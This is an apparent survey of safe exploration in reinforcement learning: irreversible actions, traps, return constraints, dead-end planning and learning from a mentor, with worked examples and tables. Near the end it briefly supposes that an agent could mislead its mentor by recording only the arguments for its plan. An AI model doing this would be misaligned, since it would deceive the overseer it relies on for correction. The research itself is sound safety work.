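|---|---|---|---|
| With T | No | No (1 and 0) | No |
| Without T or the door | Yes | Yes (1) | Yes |
| Door, W pays 2 | No | Yes (2) | Yes |
| Door, W pays 0.5 | No | No (1 and 0.5) | No |

If W gives a reward of 2 per step, the agent should go through the door as soon as it can. It can never come back, but it loses nothing by this, whereas an agent that stays in s3 to avoid an irreversible move loses 1 per step. If W gives a reward of 0.5 per step, it is a trap, and an agent that enters loses 0.5 per step forever.

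The transitions are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on transitions must treat both doors alike. Irreversibility is different from harm because whether the agent can undo an action depends only on the transitions, while whether the action does lasting harm also depends on the reward.

For environments with traps, Ryabko and Hutter also propose a weaker goal, which is the average reward the agent can still achieve after the worst possible history. They prove that one policy can achieve at least this much in every environment of a countable collection, provided that the agent can always get back to this level quickly enough. With the door and w = 0.5, the policy guarantees an average of 0.5, half of the optimum. With T, it guarantees 0, which any agent achieves.

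### When the reward is not yet known

If an agent has to explore before its designer has chosen a reward, the transitions still determine which states it can return to, but nobody can calculate the optimal gains.

Tsitsiklis (2007), in *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs*, shows that the transitions alone can sometimes rule out traps. A weakly communicating MDP has no traps under any reward function, and standard graph algorithms can quickly check whether an MDP is weakly communicating.

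If the MDP is not weakly communicating, many reward functions make the optimal gain depend on the starting state. Such an MDP has two states, each of which the agent can keep revisiting under some policy, with no policy that leads from the first to the second. One such reward function gives a high reward in the second state and almost none elsewhere. In the door example, W and s3 are such a pair, and a reward for being in s3 turns W into a trap. More generally, any action that permanently cuts the agent off from a state it could have kept revisiting is harmful under some reward function.

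Tsitsiklis describes equal gains outside the weakly communicating class as "numerical accidents". This is right when neither of two regions can be reached from the other, but too strong when the agent can move from one to the other and not back. In the door example, the gains are equal whenever the reward in W is at least the highest average reward available in the loop, because an agent in the loop can also go to W. If every reward were drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, with a single draw for W, the gains would be equal about 36% of the time, and W would be a trap the rest of the time.

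One response to an unknown reward is to penalize the agent for losing access to states. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) notes that a simple penalty for being unable to return takes its maximum value for every irreversible action, however small the effect. The paper proposes measuring the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with a baseline. If the baseline is staying in s3, an agent that goes through the door loses access to four of the model's six states, for a penalty of 0.67. Losing access to only one state would give a penalty of 0.17. But the penalty for the door is the same whether the reward at W is 2 or 0.5. The paper also discusses a measure that replaces reachability with the agent's ability to earn reward under a set of arbitrary reward functions. The result then depends on which functions the designer chooses.

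The random rewards also let us measure the value of staying able to return. An agent that goes through the door before it knows the rewards earns 0.50 per step on average. If it waits in the loop until it learns them and then decides, it earns 0.72. An agent that never uses the door, even after it learns the rewards, earns 0.64. Avoiding irreversible actions therefore helps while the rewards are unknown, but an agent that keeps avoiding them afterwards loses about 0.08 per step.

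## Exploring while keeping a way back

An agent can keep a way back only if it can tell which actions are irreversible before it tries them. It may get this information from prior beliefs, a complete model, recorded data or a map of the possible transitions. Methods that use these sources also differ in whether they let the agent take an irreversible action on purpose.

### Planning for a recall

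Moldovan and Abbeel call a policy δ-safe if an agent following it can return home with probability at least δ when recalled. Ideally, the agent would follow the δ-safe policy that explores most.

Moldovan and Abbeel show that finding such policies is NP-hard, using a version of the satisfiability problem in which every clause contains three statements. The way home has one stage per clause. At each stage the agent picks one of the three statements, and it can move on only if that statement is true. It considers all assignments of true and false equally likely. It therefore has some chance of getting home exactly when at least one assignment satisfies every clause. (An agent that stays at home is always safe, so the hard part is checking whether a given outing is.)

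Their algorithm therefore uses a stricter condition that is easy to check. It replaces all the environments the agent considers possible with a single MDP that has the average transition probabilities, and adds a correction for uncertainty to each action:

σ(s, a) = sum over s′ of E[min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a))]

Here P is the uncertain transition probability and p is its average. The correction is 0 if the agent knows the probabilities exactly, and negative otherwise.

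Suppose the only way home is through a door that is either always open, with probability q, or always locked. In the average MDP, each try opens the door with probability q. The correction is −2q(1 − q) per try. The lower bound v on the chance of getting home then satisfies

v = −2q(1 − q) + q × 1 + (1 − q) × v

so v = 1 − 2(1 − q). The true chance of failure is 1 − q, and the bound doubles it. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's test worlds, the agent has an 80% chance of being able to return from a step to the east, but the algorithm takes that step only if δ is at most 0.6.

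After every step, the algorithm updates the agent's beliefs and makes two calculations. It finds the return policy with the highest lower bound v(s) from each state. It then looks for the exploration policy that collects the most reward and exploration bonus, subject to

E[sum over t = 0, 1, 2, … of γ^t × ((1 − γ) × v(sₜ) + γ × σ(sₜ, aₜ))] ≥ δ

where 1 − γ is the chance of a recall at each step. Linear programming solves both problems efficiently. The exploration bonus can come from most existing methods that reward unfamiliar actions. The best policy often mixes several actions at random, which sometimes led to aimless wandering, so the algorithm takes the safest action in the mix.

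Before each calculation, the algorithm also makes the agent's current state its new home. The constraint therefore limits the risk of each new plan, but not of the whole run. If an agent with δ = 0.98 took an independent 2% risk fifty times, it would have a 36% chance of avoiding every irreversible mistake.

### Cliffs and craters

Moldovan and Abbeel first tested the algorithm in grid worlds where each square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can go down any cliff but climb only one level at a time. When it enters a square, it sees the heights of the neighbouring squares, and its exploration bonus is proportional to the number of new squares a move would reveal.

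Without the safety constraint, the agent headed for the largest bonus and got stuck at the bottom of a cliff before it had seen the whole map. With the constraint, it avoided irreversible moves and uncovered the whole map. In one world, it did not take a descent at first because it had seen no way back up, but took it after seeing more of the map. The constraint also increased the share of the map that the agent uncovered in randomly generated worlds, because the agent went longer without getting stuck.

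The second test simulated a rover on a real area of Mars, 2 km by 1 km, divided into squares of 20 metres. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only those of up to 5 degrees. It started with height measurements from orbit and could measure nearby heights more accurately. The table shows how much it reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured by entropy, in 15,000 steps.

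| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. Even the most cautious setting in the table did more than twice as well, and δ = 0.70 did 11 times as well. With δ = 1, the rover could not explore at all, because a way back was never completely certain. At δ = 0.98, using the average transition probabilities without the correction worked as badly as having no constraint.

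The table has only one result per safety level, all from one piece of terrain. A rover that accepts a 30% risk of not getting back could do much worse elsewhere, so the table does not show that 0.70 is a good choice. The comparison with the unconstrained rover is more convincing because the grid worlds show the same effect.

In both tests, the agent could see a cliff before going over it. Moldovan and Abbeel stress that learning about actions before trying them is critical for safety. Suppose the agent in the six-state example considered "forward" and "side" in s0 equally likely to lead to T. Either action would then have a 50% chance of trapping it, so no policy would be δ-safe for δ above 1/2 if the recall came late. The agent therefore needs beliefs that distinguish its first irreversible step from harmless ones before it takes that step, and the safety guarantee holds only if those beliefs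 are accurate.

### The cost of always being able to return

The return constraint treats every one-way step as a risk, even a good one. In the version of the six-state example without T, it would treat the one-way door from s3 to W as a risk even if W gave a reward of 2 per step.

Suppose the chance of a recall is 10% at each step and δ = 0.8. A plan to enter W at a fixed time then meets the constraint only if a recall before that time is at least 80% likely, so the agent must wait until step 16. But the algorithm makes a new plan after every step, so the earliest permitted time keeps getting later. The agent can wait in s3 forever, losing 1 per step.

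Moldovan and Abbeel mention other constraints that fit the same framework, such as a minimum expected total reward. This constraint would let the agent go through the door, but only if the agent already had a good idea of the rewards in W.

*Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) also limits lost reward. In each episode, the agent may explore until its estimated loss relative to a cautious baseline policy exceeds half of a budget η. It then follows the baseline, and resumes exploring in a later episode once it reaches the state where it stopped. When each episode is one patient or student, this prevents the agent from running all its risky experiments on the same person.

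The guarantee assumes that every policy reaches every state within half an episode on average, and that no single exploratory action loses more than η/2. In the six-state example with ten-step episodes, going from s0 to T loses 7. The budget η would therefore have to be at least 14, which is twice what the best policy earns in an episode and too large to constrain anything. A loss budget of this kind spreads out small mistakes but assumes that the agent can recover from them.

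### Planning with dead ends

A planner can require a path to a goal instead of a way back. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) defines a dead end as a state from which no policy can reach the goal. In the six-state example, T is a dead end if the goal is s3. W is not a dead end if it is the goal, so this requirement does not rule out an irreversible step that leads to the goal.

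The standard theory is about finding the policy that reaches the goal at the lowest expected cost, and it assumes that there are no dead ends. If dead ends exist but the agent can avoid them all from its starting state, existing search algorithms need little change. They start with cost estimates that are too low and raise them step by step. The estimates for dead ends grow without limit, while those for useful states settle, so the search soon stops choosing routes into dead ends.

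The problem is harder if every policy has some chance of ending in a dead end, because they all then have infinite expected cost. Kolobov and colleagues propose a finite penalty D for cases where the loss from failure is limited. Their example is a traveller with a ticket for a concert in another city. A private jet would almost certainly arrive in time, but a cheap flight with a connection makes more sense if missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket. For cases such as climbing Mount Everest, where failure may mean death, they propose maximizing the chance of reaching the goal and, among policies that tie, choosing the one with the lowest average cost over successful attempts.

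Charging D only in dead ends has an odd consequence. Suppose the only action in a state costs ε(D + 1) and leads to the goal with probability ε and otherwise to a dead end. The expected cost of that state is

ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε) × D = D + ε

which is more than the cost of a dead end, although the agent can still succeed. Kolobov and colleagues therefore allow the agent to give up in any state for a payment of D. This caps every cost at D and turns the problem into an ordinary one without dead ends.

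The two criteria can disagree if D is too low. Suppose a safe route to the goal costs 3, while a risky one costs 1 but has a 50% chance of ending in a dead end. The risky route has an expected cost of 1 + D/2. If D is below 2, giving up immediately minimizes expected cost. Between 2 and 4 the risky route does, and above 4 the safe route does. At D = 4 the routes have the same expected cost, even though the risky one reaches the goal only half the time.

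Kolobov and colleagues prove that there is always a threshold above which the two criteria choose the same policies, but they know of no principled way to find it. In the example, the threshold is 2 divided by the chance of failure on the risky route, so it rises from 4 to 200 if that chance falls to 1%, and to 2 million if it falls to one in a million. A planner that maximizes the chance of success would avoid even a one-in-a-million risk, whatever else it had to sacrifice.

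In practice, a rough guess for D may be enough. On 21 standard planning problems, D = 500 gave policies that were optimal by both criteria. Solving the problems with this penalty was at least ten times faster than maximizing the chance of success directly. Raising D to 500 million changed the solving time by a factor of at most 1.5.

All these calculations require the full model, including the transition probabilities. With that model, the planner can find the dead ends before the agent moves, so the agent has nothing to explore.

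### Learning from recorded accidents

An agent without a model can try to learn one from recordings. In *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026) present CoLaP (Contingent Latent Planning), a method that builds on a world model, a neural network that predicts what the agent will see after each action. The network represents every image as a list of numbers called an embedding. The usual planner searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted final embedding is closest to the embedding of a picture of the goal.

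Chowdhury and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that can cross a patch of ice or go around it. The direct path takes 10 time steps (of five actions each), but the agent falls through the ice with probability 1/2. If it falls, it never arrives, so it is counted as taking the full episode of 50 steps. The detour takes 20 steps.

direct path: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30

detour: 20

The detour is better by 10 steps. The episode length acts as a finite penalty for failure here. With episodes of 30 steps the two paths would tie, and with shorter ones the agent should risk the ice. With episodes of 50 steps, the direct path is better if the chance of falling is below 25%.

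The usual planner crosses the ice because its world model predicts the average of the possible outcomes, which lies somewhere between crossing and falling and matches neither. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that no amount of searching can correct this. They construct two environments with the same average predictions, one where the crossing is safe and one where the agent may fall. A planner that uses only the averages must choose the same path in both. With the numbers from the ice example, it loses 10 steps either by taking the detour in the safe environment or by crossing in the dangerous one.

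CoLaP therefore draws eight random futures for each plan. A small extra network turns each average prediction into a sample of what might happen. Its training favours samples that are close to the real outcome but differ from one another. Chowdhury and colleagues train it on 5,000 episodes that the world model has not seen, because the world model makes smaller errors on its own training data, which would make the outcomes look too predictable.

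### A distance that differs by direction

If a planner scores each future by its distance from the goal, an agent that has fallen through the ice near the goal would score better than one that is safely on the detour, even if the planner predicts the fall. CoLaP replaces this distance with d(z, z′), an estimate of the fewest steps needed to get from embedding z to embedding z′, which can differ from d(z′, z).

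Training increases d between random pairs of images but keeps it at about 1 or less between consecutive images in a recording. The distance d must also obey the triangle inequality, so a route through an intermediate state is never shorter than d. Because the recordings include agents falling in but never climbing out, the estimated distance stays at about one step for falling in and grows large for climbing out. CoLaP can therefore learn which outcomes are irreversible without any being labelled as failures.

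A symmetric estimate could not do this. If z is the agent's position on the ice, z′ its position after falling and g the goal, symmetry and the triangle inequality give

d(z′, g) ≤ d(z′, z) + d(z, g) ≤ 1 + d(z, g)

The fall would add at most one step to the estimated journey, although the agent can never complete it.

CoLaP scores a plan by its average time to the goal over the eight futures. For each future, it counts the steps until arrival and, if the agent has not arrived when the plan ends, adds the estimated time from there. This estimate is optimistic because d measures the fewest steps that the recordings make possible. If some recorded agents crossed the ice safely, d is calculated as if the crossing were available. The risk therefore affects the score only when the ice is within the planning range, usually five steps. The agent replans after every two steps, so the ice comes into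 range before the agent reaches it.

### Looking before choosing

CoLaP also credits plans for gathering information. Suppose two doors lead to the goal, each in 10 steps, and one is locked at random. An agent that picks the wrong door loses 8 steps, so guessing takes 14 steps on average. Checking a switch that shows which door is locked adds 2 steps, for a total of 12. For a planner that has to commit to one sequence of actions, the detour only adds 2 steps.

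CoLaP pairs each plan with an alternative. After one or two steps, it divides the eight futures into two groups according to what the agent would see, and each group continues with whichever plan reaches the goal sooner. Futures that look alike must follow the same plan, because the agent could not tell them apart. Switching plans helps only if the information arrives before the irreversible outcome, so it does little for the ice, where the agent gets no warning before it falls.

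### Results on nine tasks

Chowdhury and colleagues tested CoLaP on nine simulated tasks, running 200 episodes of each. In seven of them the agent can have an irreversible accident, which typically happens on half of its attempts to cross the hazard. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached the goal. "Usual planner" is the planner published with the same world model, and the last column gives the best result among the nine competing methods.

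| Task | Usual planner | CoLaP | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a room with thin ice | 75.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Choose between two doors, one with a cracked floor | 39.0 | 83.5 | 79.0 |
| Find the unlocked door | 0.0 | 71.0 | 68.5 |
| Move despite random pushes | 93.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reach past a thin hazardous patch | 60.5 | 92.0 | 79.0 |
| Reach past a wider hazardous patch | 57.0 | 90.5 | 79.5 |
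| Push a block around a pit | 37.5 | 13.5 | 42.0 |
| Push a block without the pusher falling into a pit | 46.0 | 50.5 | 65.5 |
| Move a cube past a hole | 0.0 | 0.5 | 32.5 |
| Average | 45.4 | 66.8 | 60.0 |

CoLaP was best or tied for best in all six tasks that involve moving or reaching. In the three tasks with objects, it did worse than policies trained directly on the recordings. The planner does poorly on these tasks even without the hazard. The safe route around the pit requires first moving the pusher away from its goal position, and the planner does not look far enough ahead to account for the later benefit. In the cube task, the embedding hardly changes when the cube moves.

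Chowdhury and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time in four of the tasks where the hazard was the main difficulty. The full method succeeded in 91.4% of episodes. Success fell to 70.1% with a single predicted future and to 63.4% with the usual distance, but only to 88.9% without branching. Giving the single-future planner over 20 times as many candidate plans, to match CoLaP's planning time, helped noticeably in only one of the four tasks.

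Branching mattered more for the locked door. With a perfect simulator and exact travel times, it raised success from 59% to 87%.

CoLaP needs recordings with enough accidents for its networks to learn how likely they are. Chowdhury and colleagues also used the simulator's record of the agent's position to find moments just before a possible accident, and made these half of the training sequences for the network that samples futures. So although the method needs no failure labels, its training used knowledge of where the hazards were. CoLaP gives no warning when an agent meets a new kind of hazard, and it could misidentify a harmless state as a trap if no recorded agent happened to leave it.

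### Deciding when to leave a region

Yu and Heidt assume the learner knows the transition graph, which lists the states each action can lead to but not the probabilities or rewards. This is less than a full model but more than CoLaP assumes. The graph is enough to divide any multichain MDP into regions the learner can explore freely, using a decomposition that Bather introduced.

Take the six-state example with T, and add the one-way door from s3 to W. The decomposition works in rounds:

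1. It looks for regions that no action leaves and within which the agent can get from any state to any other. These are T and W. It also sets aside any states from which every policy ends up in one of these regions. Here there are none, because the agent can keep going around the loop.
2. It removes T, W and every action that could lead to them, which are "side" in s0, s1 and s2 and "door" in s3. The loop from s0 to s3 is now a region of the same kind. U leads into the loop whatever the agent does, so the decomposition sets it aside as transient.

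Within a region, the agent uses only the actions that keep it there. It can undo any mistake, so ordinary learning methods work. Yu and Heidt use a form of Q-learning for average rewards, which finds the best gain available without leaving. In the example, that gain is 0 in T and 1 in the loop, and in W it depends on the rewards there.

Deciding whether to leave a region becomes a separate and much smaller problem. Each region counts as a single state, in which the agent can either stop and receive the region's gain or take one of the exits. A second Q-learning process finds the choice with the highest expected gain. In the loop, the agent leaves through the door if W gives a reward of 2 and stays if it gives 0.5. Only this decision depends on the rewards, so the regions are the same in both cases.

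Under this criterion, the agent takes a risk if the expected gain is high enough. Suppose the door led to W, which yields 2, with probability 0.6 and to the trap T otherwise. Leaving would have an expected gain of 1.2, so the agent would go despite a 40% chance of being trapped. Moldovan and Abbeel's constraint would rule out the same step for any reasonable δ.

Yu and Heidt prove that, with probability 1, their algorithm's estimates converge to the optimal gains and all the policies it produces after some finite time are optimal. The algorithm does not indicate when that time has been reached. In preliminary tests on 100 randomly generated MDPs, its policies eventually achieved the optimal gain from about 96% of the states.

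The policies often lost a lot of reward on the way to an exit, because temporary losses don't affect gain. In one of Yu and Heidt's examples, the agent can go directly to the exit, losing K in reward, or go through another state and collect a reward of 2. Both routes give the same gain, so the algorithm may take the direct one, however large K is. Two extended versions of the algorithm that also account for temporary rewards did much better on those rewards, but found policies with the optimal gain from slightly fewer states.

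An agent that knows the graph before its first irreversible step knows which steps it cannot undo, but not which of them are worth taking. To learn that, the algorithm has to sample the exits many times and measure the rewards beyond them. Yu and Heidt note that this may require several runs, and the data can also come from a simulator. In their tests, the algorithm updated every action in every state in turn. An agent with a single run could explore the loop safely and learn that staying gives a reward of 1 per step, but it could not learn W's reward without going through the door.

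Yu and Heidt suggest that a learner could discover the graph through persistent exploration. In a single run, the learner would have to try the same steps that it needs the graph to identify. An agent with neither the graph nor a simulator has to get the information another way, such as by asking for help.

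## Learning about irreversible actions from a mentor or from prior knowledge

The impossibility results for environments with traps assume that the agent can learn what an action does only by taking it. A mentor who knows an action's effects can tell the agent, or the designer can build in some of this knowledge.

In Heaven or Hell, the first action determines all later rewards. An agent that has to guess has linear regret in at least one of the two environments. If it instead asks a mentor once which action leads to Heaven and takes that action, its regret is 0 in both. One question would also be enough if there were ten actions to choose from.

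An agent that asked the mentor at every step would be just as safe, but the mentor would be choosing every action. It is harder to ask rarely and still ask before every dangerous step.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

In the setting of Plaut and colleagues, the agent has a single run without resets and knows nothing about the transitions. At any step, it can ask the mentor which action the mentor would take in the current state. The agent has two targets:

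- Its regret should grow more slowly than the number of steps.
- The number of questions should also grow more slowly than the number of steps.

An agent that meets both conditions eventually earns about as much reward per step as the mentor and rarely asks for help. Regret is measured against the mentor, who may be far from optimal, and includes the reward the agent loses by ending up in worse states than the mentor.

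The number of states may be infinite, and the agent may never see the same state twice. It therefore has to apply answers from one state to similar ones. Each state is a list of n numbers, and the distance between two lists measures how different the states are. The assumption of local generalization says that for some constant L and any two states s and s′,

TV(p(· | s, π(s)), p(· | s, π(s′))) ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

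Here π is the mentor's policy, and TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. In words, if the agent in state s does what the mentor would do in a nearby state s′, the result is almost the same as if it did what the mentor would do in s.

Plaut and colleagues give the example of X-rays that show a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a description that simply recorded the size would violate the assumption, and a better one would place the two cases far apart. The agent must be able to measure how far its current state is from the nearest relevant state where it has asked before, but it does not need to know L or the full description.

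The agent also uses a method that predicts the mentor's action. Before acting on a prediction, it looks for an earlier state within distance ε of the current one where it asked and the mentor chose the predicted action. If it finds one, it takes that action. Otherwise it asks, copies the mentor and stores the answer. At the first step it has no stored answers, so it always asks, as Heaven or Hell requires.

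In the six-state example, suppose the mentor goes forward in s0, s1 and s2 and chooses "side" in s3, and all the states are more than ε apart. The agent asks the mentor in each of these four states as it arrives. It reaches s3 after three steps and stays there without risking T. If it later guesses "forward" in s3, it finds no nearby state where the mentor went forward, so it asks again and stays.

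The agent could make a mistake only if ε were too large. If s0 counted as similar to s3, the agent might take "side" in s0 because the mentor had taken it in s3. But "forward" and "side" lead from s0 to different states, so the total variation distance is 1 and, by local generalization, s0 and s3 are at least 1/L apart. An ε below 1/L therefore rules out this mistake.

### Three reductions

The proof starts with a solution to an easier problem and converts it, in three steps, into solutions to successively harder problems. The numbers below are for a million time steps and states described by two numbers (n = 2). They leave out L, logarithms and constants, including how complex the mentor's policy may be.

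The easiest problem is predicting the mentor's actions when the mentor reveals the correct action after every guess. If the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity, the number of mistakes existing methods make grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

1. **Fewer answers.** The agent asks at random, with probability k/N at each step, and learns only from those answers. A mistake can now recur for about N/k steps before an answer corrects it, so the number of mistakes grows by this factor. With k = 100,000 random questions, there are about 10 mistakes.
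2. **Cheaper mistakes.** One mistake could still be fatal. The rule for unfamiliar states limits the damage, because the agent acts on a wrong guess only if the mentor took the same action within a distance ε. By local generalization, each mistake then adds at most L × ε to the risk of catastrophe. With ε = 0.01, ten mistakes add about 0.1.
3. **From risk to reward.** A catastrophe costs at most N, so the regret is at most about N times the added risk, plus the number of mistakes. This gives about 100,000, or 10% of the steps.

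The added risk has to tend to 0 over the whole run, since a constant risk would make regret linear. Plaut and colleagues achieve this by choosing ε and k to suit the length of the run:

ε = N^(−1/(n + 1))

k = N^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

As N grows, the agent makes more mistakes, but each becomes so much less dangerous that the total risk falls. A smaller ε also makes more states unfamiliar. In the example, covering a square of side 1 with points 0.01 apart takes about 10,000 questions per action, fewer than the 100,000 random questions.

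The final theorem bounds both the regret and the number of questions by about

N^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

It also assumes that the distribution of the next state is never too concentrated on a few unlikely states. Plaut and colleagues can drop this condition if they use a stricter measure of the policy class's complexity. They believe theirs is the first guarantee of sublinear regret for multichain MDPs with infinitely many states.

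### The cost of many dimensions

The bound grows more slowly than N for every n, but only slightly more slowly when n is large. The table shows the bound as a share of all steps, again without constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing a state (n) | After a million steps | After a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 32% | 10% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |

With n = 10, it would take 10^44 steps to bring the share down to 1%, and a camera image contains far more than ten numbers. The number of small regions that the agent has to learn about grows exponentially with n, and it can learn only by asking. Traps do not seem to be the reason for the slow decline, since Plaut and colleagues point out that an earlier regret bound for infinite-state problems without traps has the same exponent. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly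 reduce the number of questions.

They do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use. It requires a lot of computation for large policy classes, and it assumes that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. Detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is a major open problem in machine learning. But they cite an earlier proof that no algorithm can avoid catastrophe in this setting without local generalization, even if the mentor's policy comes from a simple class.

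The algorithm never uses observed rewards, so its guarantee holds for any reward function with values between 0 and 1. But this also means the agent cannot find out that it could do better than the mentor.

### Learning which actions are safe

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning uses the mentor mainly to find out which actions are safe, and lets the agent work out for itself which of them are best. The mentor must meet two conditions in every state:

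- The mentor never takes an action that enters a trap.
- The mentor takes a long-run optimal action with more than some minimum probability p.

A mentor can meet these conditions and still earn very little reward. Suppose the mentor in the six-state example goes forward in s0, s1 and s2 but chooses at random in s3. The mentor avoids T but earns one reward every five steps on average, for a gain of 0.2. An agent that always delegated would have the same gain, whereas the best policy has a gain of 1.

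Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the transitions and the mentor's behavior. The agent knows the reward for each state. As in posterior sampling, it draws a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. It takes an action itself only if the mentor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. Such an action is safe because the mentor takes only safe actions. Otherwise, the agent delegates the step to the mentor and updates its beliefs.

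In Heaven or Hell, the two hypotheses predict different mentor actions. Whichever hypothesis the agent draws, the agent's preferred action fails the check, so it delegates to the mentor. The mentor's choice then shows which hypothesis is true, and the agent never has to ask about that step again.

Each delegation is informative because it happens only when the hypotheses disagree about the mentor. The agent discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold η. If it starts with M equally likely hypotheses, its initial uncertainty is ln M, and each delegation removes at least about η × p of it on average. The expected number of delegations is therefore at most about

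ln M / (η × p)

Discarding a hypothesis is risky because it might be the true one. Kosoy reduces η as γ approaches 1, so that this risk tends to 0. With a horizon of H = 1/(1 − γ), regret then grows like H^(3/4) and the number of delegations like H^(1/4). For H = 100 million, ignoring constants, that gives a regret of 1 million and 100 delegations.

The worst-case bound has large constants, including a factor of M^(3/2). For 100 hypotheses this factor is 1,000, which makes the bound uninformative until H exceeds 10^12, even without the other factors. But the regret is relative to the optimal policy, so the theorem proves that the agent can surpass its mentor.

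### Sample runs and general environments

Help can also come as rollouts instead of advice. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard and colleagues, 2019), the learner names a policy and receives a rollout, a sample of what happens when something follows that policy. In Heaven or Hell, a rollout of "take action 1" would show where the action leads without the agent going there. This requires someone or something that can run the policy without harming the agent, but it does not have to know which policy is good.

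For a large class of multichain MDPs, the algorithm's "active regret", as the paper calls it, is of order √N, and it requests only about log N transitions. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps would give a regret of 1,000 and 14 requested transitions. Plaut and colleagues note that the bound also depends on a quantity specific to each MDP, so it is not uniform over all multichain MDPs, whereas their own bound is uniform over the MDPs that meet their assumptions.

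Cohen and colleagues respond to their theorem about destruction by proposing Mentee, an agent that works in any computable environment. It keeps a probability distribution over possible environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. It maximizes expected reward under its current beliefs when it exploits, and lets the mentor act when it explores.

Mentee defers more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. Let V(m, j) be the information that, j steps ago, it expected to gain from letting the mentor act for m steps. The probability of deferring is

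sum over m ≥ 1 and j = 0, …, m − 1 of (1/(m²(m + 1))) × min(1, (η/m) × V(m, j))

where η is now a constant that sets how readily the agent explores. The weights add up to 1, so the result is a valid probability. The formula covers every length m because some facts only come to light after many steps.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of deferring tends to 0 and that Mentee's value is eventually at least as high as the mentor's, provided that Mentee looks only a bounded distance ahead. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it can't keep deferring with more than some fixed probability, because it would then gain infinite information. Once it has little left to learn from the mentor, it can predict the mentor's value accurately and would detect if its own policy were worse.

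Like asymptotic optimality, this guarantee does not penalize Mentee for entering a trap, because the guarantee then compares Mentee with a mentor in the same trap. Cohen and colleagues say that only the exploration is safe and that Mentee could still destroy itself while exploiting if it generalizes badly.

An approximate version of the Mentee agent ran on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of the steps and earned more than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. It learned from the mentor where it was safe to go and then returned to the rewards, whereas the mentor wandered past them.

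All four guarantees are theorems, but they rest on different assumptions.

| Method | What the outside source provides | Environment | Computation | Can the agent surpass the mentor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | The action of any fixed policy in a known class | MDP, possibly with infinitely many states | Expensive for large policy classes | No way to learn how |
| Kosoy | Safe actions, sometimes the best one | Finite MDP | Beliefs over a finite list of hypotheses | Yes, by theorem |
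| Maillard and colleagues | Rollouts of policies the learner names | Finite MDP | Tested on small grid worlds | There is no mentor's policy to match |
| Cohen and colleagues | The action of any policy the agent considers possible | Any computable environment | Idealized, approximated in tests | Yes in tests, but the theorem covers only matching |

### When the mentor makes mistakes

A real mentor will sometimes choose badly. If each of the mentor's choices has a fixed chance of leading into a trap, an agent that keeps asking the mentor will eventually enter one, just as an agent that explores at random would.

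Suppose the agent asks N^(2/3) questions in N steps and the mentor makes a fatal mistake 0.1% of the time. In 10,000 steps the agent asks about 464 questions and has a 63% chance of surviving them. In a million steps it asks 10,000 questions and has about a 0.005% chance of surviving.

The longer the agent will run, the more reward it can lose in a trap, so a sensible mentor should take more care and make fewer fatal mistakes in longer runs. If the chance of a fatal mistake is 1/N per question in a run of N steps, the total risk is at most 4.6% for 10,000 steps and 1% for a million. Regret can then grow more slowly than N, even though the risk is never zero. This works only if the mentor's error rate falls faster than the number of questions grows, which is impossible for a person whose error rate cannot fall below 0.1%.

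Kosoy's check treats an action as safe if the mentor might take it, so every action passes if the mentor might take any action by mistake. The agent would instead have to estimate the expected loss from each action, and delegate to the mentor whenever no action has a low enough expected loss.

The mentor's mistakes affect Plaut and colleagues' guarantee differently, because the guarantee compares the agent with the mentor. If the mentor's policy has a fixed chance of entering T on every lap of the loop, the mentor will eventually be trapped too. The agent can then match the mentor and still end up with a gain of 0, so the theorem holds but does not ensure that the agent avoids T.

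A mentor may also be reliable only in familiar situations. Someone who would never build a nuclear reactor may not know what to do with one that the agent has half built. Kosoy's theorem rules this out by assuming that the mentor acts safely in every state. In practice, the agent could write down its reasoning and pursue a plan only if the mentor would have acted on the same explanation. But it could still mislead the mentor by writing down only the arguments for the plan.

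### Knowing some of the dangers in advance

A designer who knows which actions are dangerous can forbid them. If the agent in the six-state example is forbidden to take "side" in s0, s1 or s2, it cannot reach T, and even random exploration will lead it to s3. The list of forbidden actions has to be complete, since a single omission, such as "side" in s2, lets the agent reach T. Kosoy argues that human knowledge is often too complex and intuitive to write down in this form, which is a reason to prefer a mentor.

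Another option is to give the agent one safe policy. "Always forward" keeps the agent out of T forever, but it earns nothing and does not show which departures from it are safe. Plaut and colleagues note that earlier work with a known safe policy also resets the agent periodically.

### The expanding safety envelope

Kosoy's expanding safety envelope is a proposal for reaching an optimal policy from a few known safe actions. Each hypothesis comes with a set of actions marked as safe, meaning they do not lower the optimal gain. In every state, at least one of the marked actions must be optimal in the long run.

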